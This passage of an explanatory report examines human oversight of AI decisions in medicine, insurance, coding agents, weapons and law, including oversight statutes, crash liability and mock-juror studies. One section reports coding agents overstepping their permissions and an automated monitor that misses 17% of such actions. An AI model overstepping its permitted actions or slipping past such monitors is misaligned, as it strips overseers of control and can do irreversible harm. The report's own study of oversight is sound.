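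A clinician in a rehabilitation unit described a real summary that was well written and listed the patient's medicines, but did not explain the dose of an anticonvulsant or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. Checking for false statements would not have revealed these omissions. The reader had to reconstruct the reasoning from other records, which can take far longer than reading the summary.

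These accounts come from 64 Reddit threads whose writers the researchers could not verify. Only seven threads were mainly about AI in documentation or communication, and four of those supplied most of the evidence on checking. Atiku and colleagues did not observe any AI-assisted discharge of a newborn. The study is best read as a well-described hypothesis, and it includes evidence against that hypothesis. One clinician always read the generated summary, checked the details and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent. Others said that links from each statement to its source made checking easier.

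Much depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves. One contributor predicted that administrators would fill it with more cases. Suppose a doctor has five hours for discharge summaries and used to write 20 of them, at 15 minutes each. With AI drafts, each one takes six minutes to check, so she finishes in two hours. Her manager sees three spare hours and raises her load to 60. She now has only five minutes per summary, so she can properly check 50 at most. She signs the other ten without a proper check, and the record doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

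In the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation*, Castro (2026), a physician, proposes that no AI-generated recommendation should carry authority without explicit, documented human attestation. This would clarify who is responsible for the record, but the doctor with 60 summaries would have to sign 60 more declarations with no more time to review what she is attesting to. Castro also asks for audit trails that demonstrate meaningful engagement, which could help more if they showed, for instance, whether she had opened the source notes.

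### From approving to watching

A coding agent typically asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, so a programmer can face dozens of requests in an afternoon. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove that programmers have stopped reading the requests. Most may have been harmless, and the doctors in Utah's prescription pilot looked at every renewal and accepted about as large a share. Programmers who turn down one request in 14 are evidently reading some of them. To find out whether they turn down the right ones, someone would have to plant requests that they should refuse.

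Many users stop approving each step as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the difficulty of the work they give the agent.

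Watching the agent can be a better use of attention than approving every request, since the programmer concentrates on the moments that look suspicious. But an interruption, unlike an approval, may come after the agent has acted. The delay hardly matters if the agent has changed a file and the programmer has kept the earlier version, but it matters a great deal if the agent has deleted a database or sent an email.

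Anthropic's "auto mode" gives much of the checking to another AI model, which blocks actions it considers unsafe. In the company's tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Switching to auto mode would add some protection for a programmer who had already turned off approval requests, but would probably remove some for one who carefully reads every request.

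Automated checking also leaves people with records to review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff.

### What each remedy gives up

An organisation that cannot review everything can send people fewer cases and have them examine each one more carefully. If Cigna had picked out the most doubtful 10% of its 300,000 denials and given each ten minutes, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours, or 16 full-time doctors for the two months. Concentrating attention worked in the Swedish mammography trial, but at least one radiologist still read every scan. At Cigna, 270,000 denials would have had no reviewer, so the patients' protection would have depended on how well the software identified its own doubtful denials.

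Random sampling does not depend on that ability. A thorough review of 1% of the denials would take 250 hours, less than one doctor's time. If one denial in ten were wrong, she would find about 300 mistakes among her 3,000 cases and could estimate the overall error rate to within about a percentage point. The other 29,700 wrong denials would stand unless the company went back and found them. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a faulty rule that causes the same mistake thousands of times, but it does little to protect a particular patient. It can also miss rare faults. If a fault affected 30 claims, a 1% sample would miss all of them about three times in four.

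When a rule generates most of the decisions, reviewing the rule itself may be the best use of a doctor's time. If a specialist had spent a week studying which patients need the nerve test before Cigna added it to the list, that would probably have done more good than 17,800 signatures a year. But doctors who review only the rule do not consider unusual patients whose illnesses nobody anticipated when writing the list, so this approach works only alongside an easy way to request an individual review.

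A cap on volume keeps a person on every case. At five minutes a claim, a doctor could sign no more than 12 an hour. She would have time to review each claim, but she might still click through them and wait for the hour to end. A cap is also expensive, since Cigna would have needed those 78 doctors. It would be less expensive for AI-drafted records. Atiku and colleagues recommend measuring how long checking takes before raising anyone's workload, and protecting that time. In the discharge summary example, this would limit the doctor to 50 a day instead of 60, which is still two and a half times as many as she used to write. Nobody has yet tested whether such limits improve the records.

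Any cap also requires a rule for the cases that nobody reviews in time. If an insurer had to pay every claim its doctors had not reviewed within a month, a shortage of reviewers would cost it money and give it a reason to hire more or contest fewer claims. If unreviewed claims counted as denied, the shortage would cost patients money instead. A hospital has a harder choice, because delaying an antibiotic order can do as much harm as letting it through unread.

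## What the law says about who must decide

Legislators have tried to stop approval from becoming a formality by requiring that a person make certain decisions, or at least be able to change them. Any such rule needs a test for when a person counts as the decider. Some tests require only formal authority, meaning that a qualified person had the right to refuse. Others require a court or regulator to find out how much influence that person actually had, so an approval that passes the first kind of test can fail the second.

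### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even these decisions require safeguards, which normally include the chance to have a human intervene, to put one's case and to contest the decision.

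The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have a clerk sign each decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

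The court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even though another company sends the refusal.

The court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores, and the bank generally could not explain it because it doesn't know it. OQ would then have been unable to get the explanation she had a right to. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was produced.

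This is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority, because the bank's formal right to lend to someone with a low score did not settle who made the decision. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. The CJEU did not say how often banks must refuse people with low scores for the score to count as a decision, so anyone relying on the judgment needs evidence of what happens to those people.

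### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets out what a person overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do, whether or not she decides each case. High-risk systems include many medical devices, as well as software for credit scoring and for triaging emergency patients.

Article 14 places duties mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much of this a given product needs is open to dispute.

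Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, such as a hospital, must appoint overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital would fail this test if it appointed a trainee who was not allowed to contradict the software. It is less clear whether it would fail if it gave a consultant only 30 seconds per case. Too little time could count as a lack of support, but the article sets no minimum.

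*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of duties. It argues that the current text leaves automation bias too much to providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes. A manufacturer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor gets. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of the bias may not help much.

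The Act's general rule only requires that somebody be able to intervene, but the Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

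| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if unchanged | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

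The third row matters to hospitals because a private clinic that installs a diagnostic tool in July 2028 and never significantly changes its design may never have to meet Article 26 for that tool. The omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

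Hospitals would probably benefit from the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings et al., 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations. Fines for breaking the rules for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it is taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026.

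The new law also now allows organisations to let software make many significant decisions, as long as they inform people, hear their objections and let them obtain human review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

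This freedom is more limited in medicine because the Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Software can make those decisions alone only if the patient explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law provides for it and there is also a substantial public interest. A hospital therefore has more reason than a shop to show that its staff are meaningfully involved.

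The ICO has long held that meaningful human involvement requires more than a signature. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier guidance that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, explains that under the current test, a person must be able to exercise "real influence" before the decision takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

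The same report applies the test to a recruitment tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. A manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the regulator's view, the software alone rejected the red candidates, even though the manager clicked the button and could have done otherwise, while the green candidates received a human decision because she weighed their answers.

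Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their software only supported decisions, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also rejects the argument that choosing the weights behind the scores counts as human involvement, because that work was finished before any candidate applied and could not change a particular result.

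The ICO's *What is ADM* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, it counts as automated decision-making, even if a patient can ask for a review later. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision, from human intervention, which is a remedy afterwards.

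The test could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the draft guidance is meant to inform a statutory code, and the Act lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The Act also contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision made by an officer who approves every recommendation unread passes this test, because the officer had that opportunity, but would probably fail the general one.

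### Whether the doctor can check the reasoning

In the United States, the FDA regulates some software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

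The FDA explains how it applies this in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. The doctor should have a plain-language account of the data and logic behind a recommendation, and should be able to see which patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review that information. The revision is more permissive in other respects. The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer several options. It now says it will not enforce its device rules merely because the software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

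This test depends on what the manufacturer intends and what the doctor could do, so her actual behaviour is largely irrelevant. Software that sets out its reasons clearly can remain exempt even if she never reads them. The test also assumes that seeing the basis for a recommendation helps doctors to judge it, which the experiments on explanations support only weakly.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the manufacturer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. Federal device law allows software to make a diagnosis, as the authorisation of IDx-DR shows, but it requires more evidence about the software when a person can't check it.

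### Denials that only a clinician may make

Some states reserve certain decisions for people. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

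Without the second requirement, an insurer could have a doctor sign denials in batches, as former employees said Cigna did, and still satisfy the rule that a doctor must decide. In California, a doctor who never opens the file has not done what the law requires, even if she holds the right licence and the denial is correct. The law does not require her to disagree with the software at any particular rate, or to show that she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

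Other states have slightly different rules. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor could comply and still give the software's recommendation a great deal of weight. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read broadly, that could cover a doctor who starts from the software's recommendation and adds little of her own. A narrower reading would allow this, because the doctor made the whole determination and the software only informed her.

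### One score, followed 95% of the time

Suppose a company sells a score that predicts how much a patient with a broken hip will benefit from a stay in a rehabilitation unit. A doctor decides who gets a place, and her decision matches the score's recommendation in 95% of cases. For the California test, suppose she works for an insurer and decides whether it will pay for the stay.

The 95% figure alone is not enough to decide whether any of these tests is met. Suppose the score recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor departs from it 50 times. If she departs from it only to admit patients with low scores, she refuses 150 of the 200 low-scoring patients, or 75%. If she departs from it only to turn away patients with high scores, she refuses all 200 low-scoring patients. Agreement is 95% in both cases, but only the second resembles the banks' conduct in the SCHUFA case.

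| Test | What matters | Result for the doctor with the score | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Whether the outcome draws strongly on the score | The score is probably the decision if nearly everyone with a low score is refused | Real |
| AI Act, once it applies | Whether she is competent, trained, supported and able to override | Can pass at 95% or even 100% | Mainly formal, plus the means to use it |
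| UK data law | Whether she had real influence in this patient's case | May pass for patients she considered and fail for those she waved through | Real |
| FDA | Whether the maker intends her to be able to review the basis | Can pass if the reasons are clear and she has time | Neither directly; the opportunity to judge |
| California | Whether a qualified clinician decided after considering the individual patient | Passes if she reviewed each file, fails if she only signed | Formal, plus a required procedure |

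Suppose she examines every patient carefully and agrees with the score because it is good. She should pass the British and Californian tests, but the score might still count as a decision under European law if she gives it great weight. If she stopped reading the files, she would fail the British and Californian tests, even though her agreement rate could be the same. The score could still keep its FDA exemption, because the manufacturer designed it for a doctor who reads the files.

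The tests also lead to different consequences. The GDPR and the British law give the patient rights against an automated decision, such as the right to a human review. The FDA's test determines whether the product is regulated. California's law makes the insurer's denial unlawful. A hospital could therefore satisfy every rule about its software and still owe the patient an explanation of her score.

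### Judgement over the use of force

The US Defense Department has a looser standard for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department introduced the phrase in 2012 and kept it when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive was still current policy in early 2026, when OpenAI published terms from its Defense Department contract that cited it.

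The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It does not ban such weapons. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, but some are exempt, such as systems that defend a base against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. The department has deliberately not defined the "appropriate" amount of judgement, because it thinks this varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

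A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to switch the weapon on, and nobody has to approve each strike. On Liu and Liu's clinical scale, this would be delegated action, like software applying a department head's dosing protocol. The British regulator would not count the department head as involved in the decision about a particular patient. The weapons standard therefore accepts a kind of human involvement that British data law rejects for a job application. Speed explains some of the difference, since a missile defence system may have only seconds to act, but the standard also covers weapons that don't have to act that fast.

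### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that a person be free to overrule the software, and some required meaningful human involvement. He argued that the evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and struggle to tell the two apart.

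His second, more serious objection is that putting a person in charge of a faulty system she cannot correct makes the system look safe without making it safer. An agency can then adopt software it could not have justified on its merits, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer when something goes wrong. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none because it removes a reason to reject the software.

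Green proposed moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it.

People who oversee AI badly under bad conditions may do better under good ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions: the overseer needs enough power over the system, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own behaviour and the right intentions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover much of the first two. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) would go further for psychiatry, where a risk score can contribute to detaining someone. It calls for a "human-in-reasoning", who tests the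 output against the patient and records why she followed or departed from it, rather than a symbolic human in the loop. The proposal is plausible but untested, and a tired doctor can quickly write a stock reason without checking the output.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that people serve purposes besides catching errors, such as justifying a decision or treating the person affected with dignity. A patient refused a rehabilitation place because of an AI score may reasonably want somebody to hear her out, even if the score is more accurate than any doctor's judgment. A law that involves people for this reason should give them time to listen and should not count their presence as proof that the score is right.

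The AI Act also partly avoids Green's objection because oversight is not its only safeguard. Article 14 treats human oversight as protection against risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, so having an overseer is not supposed to excuse a poor product. The British approach avoids the objection differently, by sometimes letting an employer or hospital that cannot provide meaningful review admit that the software decides and offer the legal safeguards instead. That is more honest than a nominal review, but it protects fewer people than it appears to if most of those affected never challenge the result, as Cigna expected of its patients.

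Green's demand for evidence remains largely unmet. None of the five civil tests expressly requires an organisation to show that its own reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Before relying on the rehabilitation score, a hospital could test this by giving its doctors past cases, some with wrong scores, and counting how many of those scores they correct. If they corrected hardly any, appointing one of them as the overseer would meet the wording of several of these laws but give patients little protection.

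## Who is blamed when a shared decision goes wrong

A court, an employer or the press may hold an overseer responsible for a mistake that the overseer could not have stopped. It may also happen that nobody is held responsible, because the doctor, the hospital and the software company each have a good reason why somebody else should answer to the patient. Scholars have a name for each outcome and a theory of how it comes about.

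### Nobody, or the nearest person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the second outcome in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, meaning they can predict and change what it does. The maker of a lift can meet that condition. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine may not, because its behaviour comes from its training and experience and they cannot predict it. In his view, it would be unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Lin, an ethicist, told Quartz that such a gap also leaves nobody with an incentive to fix the problem.

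Critics reply that a person can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict how it will turn out. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground does not know which child it will bite. Similarly, a hospital that installs software with a known error rate knows that some patients will get wrong results, but not which ones. The law can also make a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, which compensates the people harmed but doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

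Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the first outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its maker, by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little control over. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where operators had to interpret confusing information from automated equipment. Suggestions that better pilots would have saved the two 737 MAX aircraft follow the same pattern.

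Elish's idea has some experimental support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control. When both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car.

However, calling someone a crumple zone assumes that she got more than her fair share of the blame, which is often the point in dispute. "Little control" covers both a person who could do nothing and a person who could have prevented the accident by looking up. A few well-known disasters also can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

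The two theories are compatible, because an institution that can't find anyone who clearly deserves the blame may instead blame whoever was closest. But solving Matthias's problem means finding someone to answer for the outcome, while solving Elish's means taking some of the burden off the person who already does.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

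The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each switch erased the record of her earlier movement. As a result, it did not determine in time that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

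Vasquez looked down towards her phone for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. The Tempe police estimated that an attentive driver could have started to react 143 feet from Herzberg and stopped about 43 feet short of her. A car travelling at roughly 44 miles an hour covers 143 feet in just over two seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and managers rarely looked at the recordings that would have shown a distracted driver.

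In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash.

The Tempe crash left no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Learned software misclassified Herzberg, but people had chosen to delay braking, disable the factory-fitted automatic braking and remove the second crew member, and they could have foreseen the danger of each choice. Elish's account fits better, since the only individual convicted was the one in the driving seat. But Vasquez had the right to take over, and police estimated that she would have had time if she had been watching. Her employer gave her a job that people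 do badly and supervised her little, and she did it worse than she needed to.

Criminal law has no good way to record both facts. Prosecutors must prove that a particular defendant is guilty, which is easier to do against a driver on video than against a company whose mistakes were spread over many engineers and managers. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and in Tempe it benefited the company.

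### A jury divides the fault

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

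Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that the company had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for and had led drivers to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had been pressing the accelerator, which prevented the system from braking, and he admitted that he had taken his eyes off the road.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

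| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of it | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | about $243 million |

Tesla announced that it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The company owed most of the money even though the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver. If the company had owed only its share of the compensation, it would have owed about a sixth as much. The jury's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a verdict will affect a company's behaviour.

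Benavides weakens any claim that the nearest person always shields the manufacturer, but its result may have differed so much from the one in Tempe for reasons other than the merits. McGee, the driver in Benavides, was a customer, while Vasquez, the driver in Tempe, was an employee. The families in Florida took their case to a jury, while Uber settled before a jury could divide the fault. Both drivers had looked away from the road, unlike a doctor who carefully considers an AI's advice and then rejects it, and hardly any real verdicts show how a jury would treat such a doctor.

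### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Researchers have had to use mock jurors instead. Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 American adults imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about an AI that had examined the same scan.

The table shows the results for the brain bleed. All the figures except the 72.9% come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

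| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. When the AI had been right, the share of jurors who sided against her was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. She got little protection from an AI that agreed with her, since the six-point difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

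Information about the AI's error rate helped her more. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explains the third row less well, because there the doctor and the AI agreed. Jurors may have reasoned that if the AI's all-clears are seldom wrong, a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. Either way, a doctor's defence could depend on figures that the software company holds.

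The same team published a second experiment in March 2026, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 282 participants, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after an AI had flagged the scan. In one version, she read the scan only after the AI flagged it. In the other, she read it before and after the flag and missed the bleed both times. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second.

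Jurors judged the second radiologist less harshly, even though she was wrong twice and the patient was no better off. They may have taken the first reading as evidence that she had formed her own opinion and had not dismissed the alert without considering it. A hospital that adopted double reading for this legal protection could lose the kind of saving in radiologists' time that the Swedish mammography trial achieved. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether reading twice also protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

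### When the AI recommends something unusual

In the radiology experiments, the diagnosis turned out to be clearly right or wrong. Treatment is harder to judge, because an AI may recommend something that most doctors would not do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors would react in such cases.

Participants in the study read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had to choose a dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 responses, collected in March 2020.

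Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 2,808 people: 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

Both papers group the results by whether the doctor accepted the AI's advice. The table groups them by the dose she gave.

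| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against its advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against its advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

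In the 2020 experiment, giving the dose the AI recommended raised the doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Jurors thus gave more weight to following the AI's recommendation than to following ordinary medical practice. The 2023 study of Americans found the same pattern with smaller effects, 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. Attitudes may have changed in three years, but the second study also used a different sample and slightly different question wording.

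These figures help explain the best-known result of both papers, that people judge a doctor about equally whether she accepts or rejects unusual advice. If she accepts it, she follows the AI but departs from normal practice, and if she rejects it, she does the reverse. The two effects on how people judge her largely cancel out.

"Equally" here means that the difference was smaller than half a standard deviation, roughly 0.8 or 0.9 points on this scale, a threshold the researchers set in advance. In 2020, doctors who accepted the unusual advice scored 0.54 points higher than those who rejected it, a difference too big to be chance but still below the threshold. In 2023, the difference among Americans was only 0.13 points and could well have been chance.

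The German physicians were more lenient than either group of lay people. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. Their views would matter in a system where physicians acting as court experts decide cases, but only about 60 physicians judged each version of the story, and they worked at four academic hospitals, not for courts.

All of these studies greatly simplify a trial. Participants did not hear opposing experts or discuss the case with other jurors. In the second study, the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, but a court cannot exclude inattentive jurors in this way. Scoring reasonableness is also different from reaching a verdict.

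### How fear of a lawsuit gives the AI authority

If doctors expect to do worse in court after rejecting an AI's advice, they have a reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong. The AI would then gain authority over their decisions without any change in its formal rights or its accuracy. The recruiting director who felt that departing from the software "needs defending" was worried about answering to her employer, whereas a doctor may have to defend herself in front of a jury.

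Suppose an AI raises 50 alarms about possible brain bleeds, and the radiologist correctly believes that only one is real. If she orders another scan for all 50 patients, 49 are scanned needlessly, but they are unlikely to sue. If she trusts her own reading and dismisses all the alarms, one patient comes to serious harm, and she would probably lose a lawsuit, judging by the mock jurors' figures. She is therefore legally safer ordering all 50 scans. That may well be the right medical choice for a brain bleed, but the legal incentive would be much the same for a slow-growing lump, where 49 needless biopsies could do more harm than one delayed diagnosis.

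Grayson Baird, a researcher on the radiology experiments, thinks doctors already face this pressure. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. When doctors order extra tests as a result, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort, and everyone shares the expense.

Courts make the pressure worse because they see a biased selection of cases. A patient may sue if she is harmed after her doctor overrules a correct AI, but she has no reason to sue if her doctor saves her by overruling a wrong one. Even if doctors are good at spotting the AI's mistakes, jurors will mostly hear about the times they misjudged it.

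The chemotherapy experiments limit this argument. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, neither choice was clearly safer for the doctor, so fear of a lawsuit would not push her strongly either way. Liability seems to give the AI the most authority when its advice matches what cautious doctors would normally do. This may also explain the radiology results, since following up a possible brain bleed is ordinary caution as well as the AI's advice. On this reading, the law is unlikely to push doctors into unusual treatments that an AI recommends. The greater risk is to a patient who needs an unusual treatment when the AI recommends the usual one, because her doctor would have to go against both the AI and normal practice.

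An AI's unusual advice still makes a doctor look less reasonable, even when she is free to refuse it. Among the 2023 Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose and 5.03 if it had recommended something else, although the patient was the same and she had no control over the recommendation.

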